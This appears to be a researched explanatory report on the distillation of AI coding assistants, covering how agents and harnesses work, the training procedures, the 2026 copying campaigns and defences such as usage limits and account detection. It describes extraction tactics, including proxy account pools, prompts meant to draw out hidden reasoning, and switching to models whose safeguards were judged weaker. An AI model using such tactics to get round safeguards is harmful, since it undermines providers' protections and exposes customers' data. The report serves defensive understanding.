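# Technical defences against copying AI coding assistants, and how well they work

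## What can be copied from an AI coding assistant, and how?

An AI coding assistant is a program that takes a request in ordinary language, such as a bug report, and reads files, runs commands and edits code to deal with it. Well-known examples are Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI and Gemini CLI from Google. An assistant's developer, the company that runs it, sells access, which competitors can buy too. A copier, meaning anyone who copies the assistant without permission, can either train their own model on its outputs or rebuild the software around the assistant's model. Developers have responded with usage limits, account checks, hidden reasoning, decoy data, altered outputs and hidden marks that might later turn up in a rival's model. How well these defences can work depends on what the assistant must give users to be useful.

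### The parts of an assistant

*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the textbook formula that an agent equals a language model plus a harness. The model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text. In commercial assistants, it runs on the developer's servers, and customers never see its weights, the numbers set during training. The harness is ordinary software that assembles the text for the model, carries out the actions the model requests and feeds the results back. Anthropic's glossary makes the same distinction: "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it."

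*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven harnesses and finds the same seven subsystems in each, though sometimes only in vestigial form. These are the loop that alternates between model and action, the connection to the model, the tools, the memory, the safety controls, the coordination of sub-agents, and the hooks for extensions. The smallest harness has about 100 lines of code, and the largest have as many as a million.

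Two pieces of text inside the harness matter for copying, the system prompt and the set of tool definitions. The system prompt is the standing instructions sent to the model with every request. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) prints the whole 33-line system prompt of Ark, a minimal assistant that Valente built for teaching. The prompt sets out the model's role, the format of its replies and rules such as reading a file before changing it. Each tool definition gives the model a tool's name, a description and the inputs it accepts. The definition of Codex's shell tool, for example, has fields for the command, the working directory and a time limit. Ark has five tools, and *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, a 2026 study of five harnesses, counted between 4 and 34 tools per harness.

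Much of this is on the customer's computer. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains that the Codex program on the user's computer supplies the instructions and tool definitions, while OpenAI's server adds only a system message. The program's source code is public, so there is little in Codex's harness to steal.

### One bug fix, from request to patch

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* follows a session that begins with the request "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". It takes four turns.

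| Turn | What the model outputs | What the harness does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A call to the shell tool, to run the tests | Runs them and sends back three failures |
| 2 | Calls to read the source file and its test file | Sends back the contents of both |
| 3 | An edit to the source file, then a call to run the tests again | Changes the file and reports that all three tests pass |
| 4 | A short message saying that the bug is fixed | Shows the message and stops |

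By the end of a session, the user's computer has held everything in the table, because the harness can only run a command or apply an edit that it can read. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the program also saves each message, tool call and result in a plain-text file on the user's machine, so that people can resume or rewind a session. A full record of an agent's session is called a trajectory, and it is close to a finished training example for a copier.

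The table leaves out the reasoning. Before a tool call, the model may write a reasoning trace that works out what the failures have in common and which line to suspect. Codex users see only a summary of this text. In the exchange Bolin prints, the server returns the summary with an encrypted block, which the user's program cannot read but sends back with the next request so that the model can pick up where it left off. The user sees the tool calls, the test results and the final code in full. A developer can withhold the reasoning and still have a working product, but the product has to give the user the edit.

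*The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) lists the kinds of output that can teach a rival model: answers, intermediate reasoning, sequences of tool use, corrections of errors, and feedback on proposed solutions. A single bug fix can contain most of them. A copier can also discard any session whose tests still fail at the end, although this misses some mistakes. Ark failed two of the ten small tasks that Valente set it, and both times it had passed the visible tests and failed only hidden ones. Records of such sessions are cheap to make. Ark's repair of an off-by-one error in a product catalogue took six tool calls and 2,430 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), and all ten tasks together cost less than 50 US cents. These tasks used toy programs, and work on real repositories costs more.

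### Distillation, step by step

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, so that the student acquires the teacher's abilities. The procedure for coding agents is fairly settled. *SWE-Next* (2026) chose a set of programming tasks, recorded a strong agent's trajectories on them, trained student models on those trajectories, and tested the students on standard benchmarks. The students had 7 and 14 billion parameters, and eight A100 graphics processors were enough for each training run.

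The developer sees only the first part of this process. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) measures the copier's resources by its query budget, the total number of requests it can send to the teacher, and its supply of distinct prompts. The copier then filters the answers, cleans them up and trains the student on its own machines, where the developer has no control.

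The training step itself is simple to write down. Call the prompt x and the teacher's recorded output y, a string of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on. The student's loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

Loss = −Σₜ log p_student(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

For each token in the teacher's output, the student receives the prompt and everything the teacher had written so far, and assigns a probability to the token the teacher wrote next. The loss is the sum of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities. A probability of 0.5 adds about 0.69 to the loss, 0.01 adds about 4.6, and 1 adds nothing. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the total over thousands of examples. *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) applied this loss to 4,000 recorded answers, and the students had no access to the teacher's weights or probabilities.

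The teacher did not write everything in a trajectory. Tool outputs, such as file contents and test results, came from the user's machine. A student gains little from learning to predict them, so they are best left out of the sum. *AgentTune* (2026) did this and kept only the teacher's own decisions, which raised a very small student's score on a benchmark of legal contracts by 4.8 points to 45.8%. The test did not involve code, but the same reasoning applies to code.

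### How a model picks its next token

The recorded tokens were chosen by sampling, which means that at each position the language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and software picks one at random according to those probabilities. For example, after writing "start = (page" while repairing the catalogue's page count, a model might give 60% to a minus sign, 30% to a closing bracket and 10% to a plus sign (the numbers are invented). The software would then pick the minus sign, which probably leads to the correct formula, six times in ten.

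A setting called temperature, written τ, changes how strongly the software favours the more probable tokens. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) describes a calculation equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/τ, then rescaling the results to add up to one. At τ = 1 the probabilities stay the same. At τ = 0.5 the three options above become roughly 78%, 20% and 2%, and at τ = 2 they become roughly 47%, 33% and 19%. In the limit as τ approaches zero, the software always picks the most probable token, which is known as greedy choice.

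A student model trained only on text gets the token that was chosen at each step, but not the probabilities of the alternatives. Distillation in its original form trained the student to match the teacher's whole probability distribution, which provides more information. Libon and colleagues note that many providers have since restricted access to token probabilities because of the risk of extraction. The developer can also adjust the probabilities before the software picks a token, and the defence that Savani and colleagues propose does this.

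### The teacher as grader

A copier can also have the student write the solutions and use the teacher only for feedback. *EvoOPD* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this with Gemini-3.6-Flash, a closed Google model. The student wrote programs, and a checker marked them right or wrong. For the wrong ones, Gemini located the error and wrote a hint, which was not allowed to contain the answer or a complete corrected solution. The researchers then compared the probability the student assigned to its faulty passage with and without the hint. If the hint made the passage less probable, training penalised its tokens more heavily.

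The method used reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model tries tasks and earns a reward for success, such as writing code that passes its tests. A student with 8 billion parameters scored 48.3% before training on a weighted average of five code benchmarks. Training on Gemini's written answers left the score unchanged, while RL without any teacher raised it to 51.9% and RL with the hints raised it to 53.3%. Most of the gain therefore did not depend on Gemini. The hints helped far more in mathematics, where RL reached 46.9% with them and 32.8% without.

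*Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a related method that compares the teacher's answers with the student's, draws up a marking scheme from the differences and turns the marks into rewards. In the comparison by Zhu and colleagues, this method did nearly as well as their hints in mathematics but reached only 49.1% on code, below plain RL, perhaps because tests already grade code well. The marking scheme also depends on answers written by the teacher, whereas the hints do not. A defence that alters only the teacher's solutions would therefore have little effect on a copier who asks only for hints.

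RL can also come after ordinary distillation. *SWE-Master* (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter student first on a teacher's trajectories and then by RL with real test runs. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) found that the combination worked better than either method alone on mathematics problems.

### With and without permission

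These procedures are the same whether or not the teacher's owner has agreed to them. Authorised distillation is common. Savani and colleagues point out that OpenAI offers it as a service, and researchers routinely distil from models whose weights anyone can download. Unauthorised copying of behaviour applies the same steps to a closed assistant against its terms of service, as in the campaigns that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google reported in 2026. Because copiers do not publish their results, the best evidence of what copying can yield comes from authorised work.

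Copying the harness doesn't require training a model or querying the assistant's model. Barbaste and colleagues compared versions of the same harnesses three months apart and found that they had converged. Codex had adopted Claude Code's vocabulary for hooks (user scripts that run at fixed moments in a session) word for word, and had added an importer for Claude Code's sessions and settings. OpenHands, an open-source rival, had added support for reading Claude Code's plugin format. Much of this is normal compatibility between products, and a company would struggle to call it theft.

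The value of a copied harness is less clear. The 100-line harness in the study has reported benchmark scores in the same range as those of systems a thousand times its size, though with different models and at different dates. Valente found two downloadable models generally unsatisfactory during Ark's development and got stable results only after switching to a commercial one, which also suggests that performance depends mostly on the model. But Barbaste and colleagues cite an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which automatic changes to a bare harness produced a system that solved 71.9% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a checked set of real software issues with tests. The improvement came from tools, long-term memory and the code between model and tools, and none of it came from the system prompt alone, which is the easiest part to copy.

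### From Alpaca to coding agents

The first imitation models were less capable than they seemed. In 2023, Stanford's Alpaca and several similar projects trained small open models on the outputs of OpenAI's systems, and some of their makers reported near parity with ChatGPT. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) built such models with up to 13 billion parameters and 150 million tokens of imitation data. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the outputs as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on benchmarks of knowledge, coding and problem solving, the models did no better than before the imitation training, and sometimes worse. They had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but not its ability. Using a stronger base model helped far more than adding imitation data.

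The same paper reported an exception that now looks more important than its main finding. When the researchers imitated ChatGPT only on factual questions of the kind people answer from Wikipedia, about 6,000 examples brought the student model close to the teacher. Repairing software is a much bigger task, but it is also bounded, and copiers can now collect many examples from across it. They start from better base models, record whole trajectories rather than the chat answers used in the 2023 projects, and can run tests to weed out failures.

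The results on SWE-bench Verified are much stronger. *SWE-Lego* (2026) reached 52.6% with a 32-billion-parameter student trained on 18,000 checked trajectories, without RL. *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026) reached 62.2% with a student of the same size and about 313,000 trajectories from Qwen3-Coder-480B, an open-weight model. *Open-SWE-Traces* (2026), with more than 200,000 trajectories in nine programming languages, reported 61.7%, and 36.8% on the harder SWE-bench Pro. These students learned to fix bugs, but they probably also picked up their teachers' faults, as *Open-SWE-Traces* acknowledges. The 2023 finding gives some reason to doubt that they match their teachers on other kinds of task.

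### Where a developer can intervene

A developer can act at three points. It can control who gets access to the assistant and how much they can use it, through account checks, rate limits and monitoring for accounts acting together. It can control what the assistant returns, by giving a summary instead of the reasoning trace or by altering the text so that a model trained on it learns less, which is called output perturbation. And it can try to prove afterwards that a rival's model learned from its own, for instance with a watermark, a statistical pattern in the outputs that a detector can look for. Libon and colleagues sort existing defences in much the same way, into system-level measures, output perturbation and detection.

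## What is known about the campaigns to copy these assistants?

In February 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each reported that others were trying to train models on its models' outputs without permission. Almost everything known about these campaigns comes from the three developers and the US government. They have published detailed figures for the size of the campaigns but little of the evidence about who ran them. Nobody outside the accused companies knows how much the copied data improved their models.

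### The February disclosures

The most detailed account was *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), in which Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of copying its Claude models. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 670 per account. It did not define an exchange, but if each turn of an agent's session counts as one, a programmer who fixes a few bugs a day could reach 670 within two months. In that case, the average account would not have stood out by volume alone.

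MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of the exchanges and targeted Claude's abilities in agentic coding and coordinating tools. Moonshot, with over 3.4 million, also targeted coding and tool use, along with data analysis, computer vision and the ability to operate a computer. It later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. DeepSeek was responsible for over 150,000. Anthropic says that all three campaigns targeted coding and tool use, but its list of DeepSeek's aims includes neither. It lists general reasoning, rewriting answers to politically sensitive questions, and having Claude grade other answers against a set of criteria to supply rewards for RL.

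Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Because copiers can switch between models this quickly, a defence that protects only one model has limited value.

The campaign in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) was smaller and did not focus on code. The copier used over 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini print its full reasoning instead of the usual summary. Google inferred from the range of questions that the copier wanted Gemini's reasoning ability in languages other than English. It said its systems had recognised the attack in real time and reduced the risk. Google did not name any company, but said such attempts came from researchers and private firms around the world. Ars Technica's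 *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) called the report a self-assessment that casts Google as both victim and hero.

In a memo to the US House Select Committee on China on 12 February, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American developers, according to a Bloomberg story carried by Taipei Times (2026). In passages quoted by The News, a Pakistani newspaper, OpenAI said it had seen accounts associated with DeepSeek employees reaching its models through third-party services that hid the source of the requests. It also said DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs automatically. OpenAI disclosed a further campaign on 30 September.

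### The campaigns that followed

In June, Anthropic told US senators in a letter that Alibaba's Qwen lab had used 25,000 fake accounts to copy Claude, according to Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026). Anthropic counted around 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026). Three months later, in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic gave much higher figures and accused seven Chinese companies. The table shows how many exchanges Anthropic attributed to each.

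| Company | February disclosure | September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
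| SenseTime | Not named | No count |

The September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges, more than eleven times the February total, although some of the increase may be due to better detection. The two counts for Alibaba overlap in time, so they can't be added. If both are complete, at least 122 million exchanges took place after 5 June, or about 2.2 million a day. That is consistent with the peak Anthropic reports, nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. Alibaba wanted to copy Claude's reasoning on software engineering and other long tasks. It also used Claude to help build its own training systems, which is closer to ordinary use of a coding assistant than to distillation.

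The number of exchanges is a poor measure of what a copier obtained. Zhipu, known outside China as Z.ai, rotated through 273 accounts over ten days to collect reasoning traces from Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic attributed more than 3 million exchanges to the company in that period, but in most of them Claude was cleaning up text that Zhipu had already collected. Zhipu also had Claude write programming tasks with solutions and tests, and judge the outputs of other models.

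Before releasing its GLM 5.3 model, Zhipu began copying computer security skills. It built challenges from public records of software flaws, had the best model from one of Anthropic's American competitors solve them, and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers. Its first choice had been Claude Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model. Anthropic says that Zhipu gave up on Fable because its safeguards against cyber misuse degraded the results, and that Zhipu's staff chose the other two models because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. Fable's safeguards protected it, but the copying continued with the other models. The safeguards were also designed to block dangerous security work, and there is no reason to think they would hinder someone copying ordinary bug fixes.

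Some of the other campaigns used real programmers' work. DeepSeek identified customers using its models through coding harnesses such as Claude Code and OpenCode, and sent some of their requests to Claude instead without telling them. In ten days, Moonshot relayed to Claude almost 300,000 requests from customers who believed they were using its own Kimi model, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. Xiaomi saved coding sessions from its MiMo models and replayed them through Claude. These methods exposed customers' private data to a third party. They also gave the copiers realistic prompts, which are harder to distinguish from normal use than the repetitive ones Anthropic described in February.

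### How the copiers gained access

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. The accused companies therefore relied heavily on proxy networks, pools of accounts run by resellers that pass on requests and hide who sent them. In the February disclosure, Anthropic described one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed copiers' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. The resellers open accounts with false identities and stolen cards, and use access keys stolen from legitimate customers.

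Copiers can also reach the models through cloud companies that resell them and through services that offer many developers' models in one place. Some of these services automatically remove details about the user, so the developer has less to examine. Copiers can also buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams, which costs less than paying for each request.

A copier may not need an account, because some proxy networks save the conversations that pass through them and sell the records. Anthropic found that SenseTime's training data included transcripts from such vendors. It also accused MiniMax of setting up a proxy service through a shell company, probably to collect its users' conversations. The buyer of a transcript never contacts the developer, so the developer can use account checks only against the person or reseller who made the original request.

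### The joint advisory

In September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies say that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's awareness.

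Most of the entries involve coding. Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax all sought software engineering skills, and StepFun wanted to improve the coding and agentic functions of its Step 4 model. The models Moonshot copied included GPT-5 Codex and Grok Code Fast-1, both built for programming. MiniMax also used Claude Code for its own software development, and inserted instructions meant to make it behave as a MiniMax product.

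According to the agencies, copiers switch automatically to another route when a developer blocks one, and they check the quality of their collected data to detect countermeasures. These checks are a problem for the advisory's recommendation that developers subtly alter their responses to suspected copiers. An altered response can only harm the student model if it passes the copier's checks, and a basic check for code is to run the tests.

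### The evidence about who was responsible

Anthropic says it attributed each of the February campaigns with high confidence. It used IP addresses, request metadata (the technical details attached to each request) and signs of shared infrastructure. In some cases, industry partners also reported seeing the same actors on their own platforms. DeepSeek's accounts had coordinated timing, identical patterns and shared payment methods. This is good evidence that one party controlled them, but it does not show who. To identify DeepSeek, Anthropic relied on metadata that it traced to specific researchers at the company. The metadata for Moonshot's accounts matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic also compared the timing of the traffic with the company's public product plans.

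Outsiders can check very little of this. The staff profiles and product plans are public, but the metadata is not. Publishing it could expose customers and show copiers how to avoid detection. Proxy networks also make attribution harder, because one pool of accounts can serve several companies. Anthropic found that some accounts Alibaba used had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so linking an account to one company does not prove that all its traffic came from that company.

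The advisory gives the accusations official support, but it is unclear how much the agencies relied on the developers' own data. It also lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that the agencies say DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1, its reasoning model, and V3, its general one. Those dates cannot be right, because GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. R1 came out in January 2025, too early to have been trained on either, but later versions of V3 might account for some of the entries.

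The accusations against the main companies are still fairly credible. OpenAI and Anthropic each accused DeepSeek, and five of the six companies in the advisory also appear in Anthropic's September report. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* adds that Microsoft's security researchers noticed suspicious activity in 2024, when people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek took large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. But the exact counts, and the claims about what each company did with the data, rely on Anthropic's own statements.

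### Replies and criticism

The accused companies have said little. The News reported that DeepSeek and its parent company had not immediately responded to questions about OpenAI's memo. Moonshot and MiniMax had not formally replied to the February disclosure when iTiger's *Anthropic Accuses Three Chinese AI Firms of "Illegal Distillation"* appeared. Alibaba did not answer a request for comment from the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, according to Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026). They quoted Tian Feng, former dean of a research institute at SenseTime, a company Anthropic also named three months later. Tian accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder" to hold back China's progress.

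In a paper published in *Nature* in September 2025, DeepSeek attributed R1's reasoning mainly to RL. The company told the journal's reviewers that it had not trained R1 on reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the web text used to train its base model would have included some AI-generated material. Mahmood, in written testimony to the House Select Committee on China, calls R1 the product of the first highly publicised distillation attack and cites a DeepSeek paper that describes the use of external data. The phrase "external data" is too broad to show that the data came from OpenAI.

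In response to the joint advisory, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Anthropic agrees that distillation is a legitimate method, but objects to false accounts, breaches of its terms and the use of the results to build competing models.

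Critics in the West have accused the developers of hypocrisy, because they trained their own models on other people's work. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, points out that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion in September 2025 to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries. That makes Anthropic less sympathetic, but it doesn't affect whether the campaigns took place. Anthropic also has a political interest in the subject, since it argued in its February disclosure that the campaigns strengthen the case for restricting exports of advanced chips to China, a policy it already supported.

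### How much did the copied data help?

The US agencies describe distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy and say it greatly shortens the time needed to build a leading model. They infer this largely from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Anthropic says Alibaba used the copied transcripts to help train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. It also reports that in its own research, distillation produced "significant uplift" in coding, reasoning and agentic tasks with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. It gives no scores or details of the student models, so the size of the effect is unknown.

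Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on the open model Olmo 3, was more sceptical in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, written in response to the February disclosure. He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect. For Moonshot and MiniMax, he assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, or 150 to 400 billion in total. Olmo 3's set of worked examples for fine-tuning, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant, had about 20 billion tokens. The copied data could therefore have meaningfully improved the two companies' models, but Lambert did not consider it a crucial factor. Researchers have often found that training on a strong model's outputs unexpectedly makes another model worse, and finding out which data helps takes further work.

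Lambert's total depends heavily on the assumed length of an exchange. Valente's toy bug fix used only about 400 tokens per tool call, and at that rate the two campaigns would have produced under 7 billion tokens. Exchanges on real repositories are much longer, but the gap between the two estimates shows that the published counts are a poor guide to the amount of usable data. Lambert's judgement on DeepSeek also predates the September report, in which the company's count for two weeks was 80 times the whole February figure. Some of that traffic served DeepSeek's customers and may never have become training data.

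*From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO*, an authorised project, used roughly 313,000 trajectories. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would yield about as many if each trajectory took about 40 exchanges. So the campaign was large enough to teach a model a good deal about fixing software. How much MiniMax gained depends on what its model could already do and how much of the data remained after filtering.

In a later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert argues that copied data is most useful at the start of fine-tuning, especially when a company enters a field it does not know well. The company must then do a lot of its own RL, which accounts for a growing share of the final performance. Using a rival's model to grade answers during RL probably adds less. That fits the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, in which a teacher's hints added little to RL on code.

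Lambert's post also conflicts with the joint advisory's claim that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have had any effect on K3. Anthropic's September report doesn't support the agencies' claim either, since the only attempt to copy Fable it describes is the one that Zhipu abandoned.

A direct test would be to train the same model with and without the copied data and compare the results. Only the accused companies could run this test on their own models, and none has published one. Opinions also differ on what would happen if the copying stopped. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that the abilities of distilled models might not last as developers get better at detecting and limiting the practice, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns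 to steal AI secrets* (2026). Interconnect, a newsletter unrelated to Lambert's despite the similar name, expects only a temporary setback for some Chinese companies, with independent ones suffering most because large technology groups such as Xiaomi and ByteDance have plenty of their own data.

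## Can usage limits and account checks stop the copying?

The amount of data a copier can collect is roughly the number of accounts they control, times the requests each account sends per day, times the number of days each account stays open. Usage limits reduce the requests per day, bans close accounts sooner, and identity checks make new accounts harder to open. So far, copiers have responded mainly by using more accounts. Developers therefore focus much of their effort on detecting accounts that are used together, and one group of researchers has proposed a way to make the extra accounts less useful.

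### What a cap per account can do

Coding subscriptions usually combine a flat fee with a cap on use, because every request costs the developer computing time. The cap also limits copying, but only if a copier needs more from each account than an ordinary customer does. Anthropic's figures for the campaigns against Claude give these averages:

| Campaign | Accounts | Exchanges | Average per account |
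|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax (February disclosure) | About 24,000 | Over 16 million | About 667 in total |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 25,000 | About 28.8 million | About 1,150 in total, or 26 a day |
| Alibaba, at its peak | Over 3,500 | Nearly 3 million a day | Up to 860 a day |

The figure of 26 a day is correct only if every account was active for all 45 days. If Anthropic banned some during that period, the accounts still active sent more than that per day on average.

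Valente's small teaching assistant needed six tool calls to fix a bug in a toy program. For a real repository, 40 exchanges per task is a reasonable guess. At that rate, 26 exchanges a day is less than one task, and the peak of 860 is about 21. A programmer running several agents at once could plausibly complete 21 tasks in a day, so even the peak rate isn't clearly too high for an honest heavy user.

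A cap of 200 exchanges a day per account would not have affected the average Alibaba account in the spring. At the peak, Alibaba would have needed 15,000 accounts instead of 3,500 to send the same traffic. That is a real burden, but one proxy network in the February disclosure was already running 20,000 accounts at once. The same cap would also limit an honest heavy user to five tasks a day.

Flat fees also make copying cheaper. If a subscription costs $100 a month and allows 20,000 requests (invented numbers), a customer who sends 1,000 requests pays ten cents for each, while a reseller who uses the whole allowance pays half a cent. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* reports that proxy networks sell access at a fraction of the official price. Flat fees may be part of the reason, although stolen cards and keys help too.

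A developer can instead tighten the limits only for accounts that have already misbehaved. Anthropic now does this to accounts that keep trying to extract Claude's hidden reasoning, according to 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Since 24 September 2026, Anthropic has also charged for requests that its safeguards block, provided that the safeguard wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. Ordinary users should rarely run into either measure. But the stricter limits apply only to the flagged account, so a copier can avoid them by moving to a new one unless the developer can connect the two.

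### Recognising accounts that work together

Most published detectors analyse one account at a time. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) describes three. PRADA, from 2019, monitors the distribution of an account's successive queries and raises an alarm when it departs from that of normal users. QUEEN, from 2025, tracks how sensitive the queries are and alters the model's outputs once that sensitivity passes a threshold. D-ADD, also from 2025, checks for unusual distributions within each account. All three are weak against a copier who divides the queries among many accounts so that each one looks normal.

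Providers can look for copying across accounts by comparing prompts, because a copier's prompts resemble one another. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with "complete and transparent reasoning". One such prompt is unremarkable, but tens of thousands of variations, sent from hundreds of accounts and all aimed at the same narrow ability, are strong evidence of copying. Anthropic says it has built classifiers and "behavioral fingerprinting" systems to find such patterns in its traffic, and separate tools to find coordinated activity across large numbers of accounts. It has not published their error rates.

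The developer can also link accounts by how they are run, for example when two pay with the same card. If one of them sends requests in step with a third account, the developer can add the third to the group, and continue this way until the group covers much of the campaign. Anthropic connected DeepSeek's accounts with evidence of this kind. The developer can then add up the group's traffic. If Alibaba's 25,000 accounts sent about 26 exchanges each per day, together they sent about 640,000 a day, more than any individual programmer would send.

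A copier can vary payment and timing more easily than the purpose of its prompts. Moonshot used several kinds of account and several routes of access, which Anthropic says made its campaign harder to recognise as one operation. But the purpose is harder to see in the later campaigns that relayed real customers' coding requests, because those requests have no common template, so detection has to rely more on payment, timing and network data.

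The joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI makes detection the first of three immediate recommendations. It tells developers to look for anomalous prompts, accounts, networks and behaviour, and names three signs to monitor:

- the ratio of subscriptions to usage, which would presumably expose a reseller who uses every subscription to the full;
- new accounts that go straight to their maximum usage, whereas most people start slowly with a new tool;
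- throughput on the scale of a whole enterprise.

These checks are all sensible, and none requires the developer to read anyone's code, but the activity each one flags can have an innocent explanation. For example, a company that switches to a new assistant may have hundreds of programmers on new accounts, all working at full speed from the first morning. The advisory's other two recommendations are to subtly alter the responses that suspected copiers receive and to share information between companies.

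False positives matter more as the customer base grows. As an invented example, suppose an assistant has 10 million accounts, 25,000 of which belong to copiers. A detector that catches 90% of the copiers' accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the innocent ones would flag 22,500 copiers' accounts and about 10,000 innocent ones. If it wrongly flagged 1%, it would flag nearly 100,000 innocent accounts, more than four for every copier's account it caught. At that rate, the developer could not reasonably ban accounts automatically and would need further checks.

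Developers already used some of these defences against other kinds of misuse. Toner (2026), in testimony published by the US Senate Judiciary Committee, describes distillation through purchased access as one example of the wider misuse that AI providers already try to detect and prevent. Distillation differs from other misuse because the individual requests are often harmless. A single message may reveal that a user wants help with a cyberattack, but a copier's request to fix a failing test is the same as anyone else's.

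### Identity checks and shared signals

Anthropic has tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes it says copiers most often used to set up fraudulent accounts. It doesn't explain why copiers preferred them, but such programmes often offer free credit or looser restrictions. Tighter verification probably makes each new account more expensive for copiers.

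Identity checks work best against copiers who need many new accounts quickly, especially when bans force them to keep replacing old ones. The checks do little against copiers who use stolen keys, because the keys' owners have already passed them, and nothing against those who buy saved transcripts.

If only one company applies usage limits and account checks, copiers may go elsewhere. The joint advisory says that copiers deliberately spread their work over several providers and platforms so that none of them can see the whole campaign. A cloud company may see the payment details while the model's developer sees only the prompts. The agencies therefore recommend comparing records across developers, cloud platforms and services that offer models from many companies. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities, and reports from partners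 helped it attribute some of the February campaigns.

Sharing information helps only as far as each company has useful data, and it has little when an intermediary has removed the users' details. Companies also need to agree on what counts as copying. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief that sets out common methods and targets in the hope of developing shared norms for responsible use. The brief notes that distillation's legitimate uses make the right balance particularly hard to find. A customer distilling with one company's permission could look suspicious to another.

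### Bans, and the data they deny

Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, some of them less than two hours after they began an attack, according to 许. That speed would be a great improvement if it applied to most accounts, but it is reported only for some. Copiers can also act quickly. In the campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February, they replaced banned accounts with new ones within hours, according to Just Security.

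Banning accounts quickly matters more than banning many of them. At the peak rate of Alibaba's campaign, an account would send about 70 requests in two hours. If every account lasted only that long, a copier would need more than 220,000 accounts to collect the 16 million exchanges in the February disclosure, compared with the 24,000 that the three companies used. Copiers could respond by sending requests faster, but a usage limit would restrict how many exchanges they could collect from each account before it was banned.

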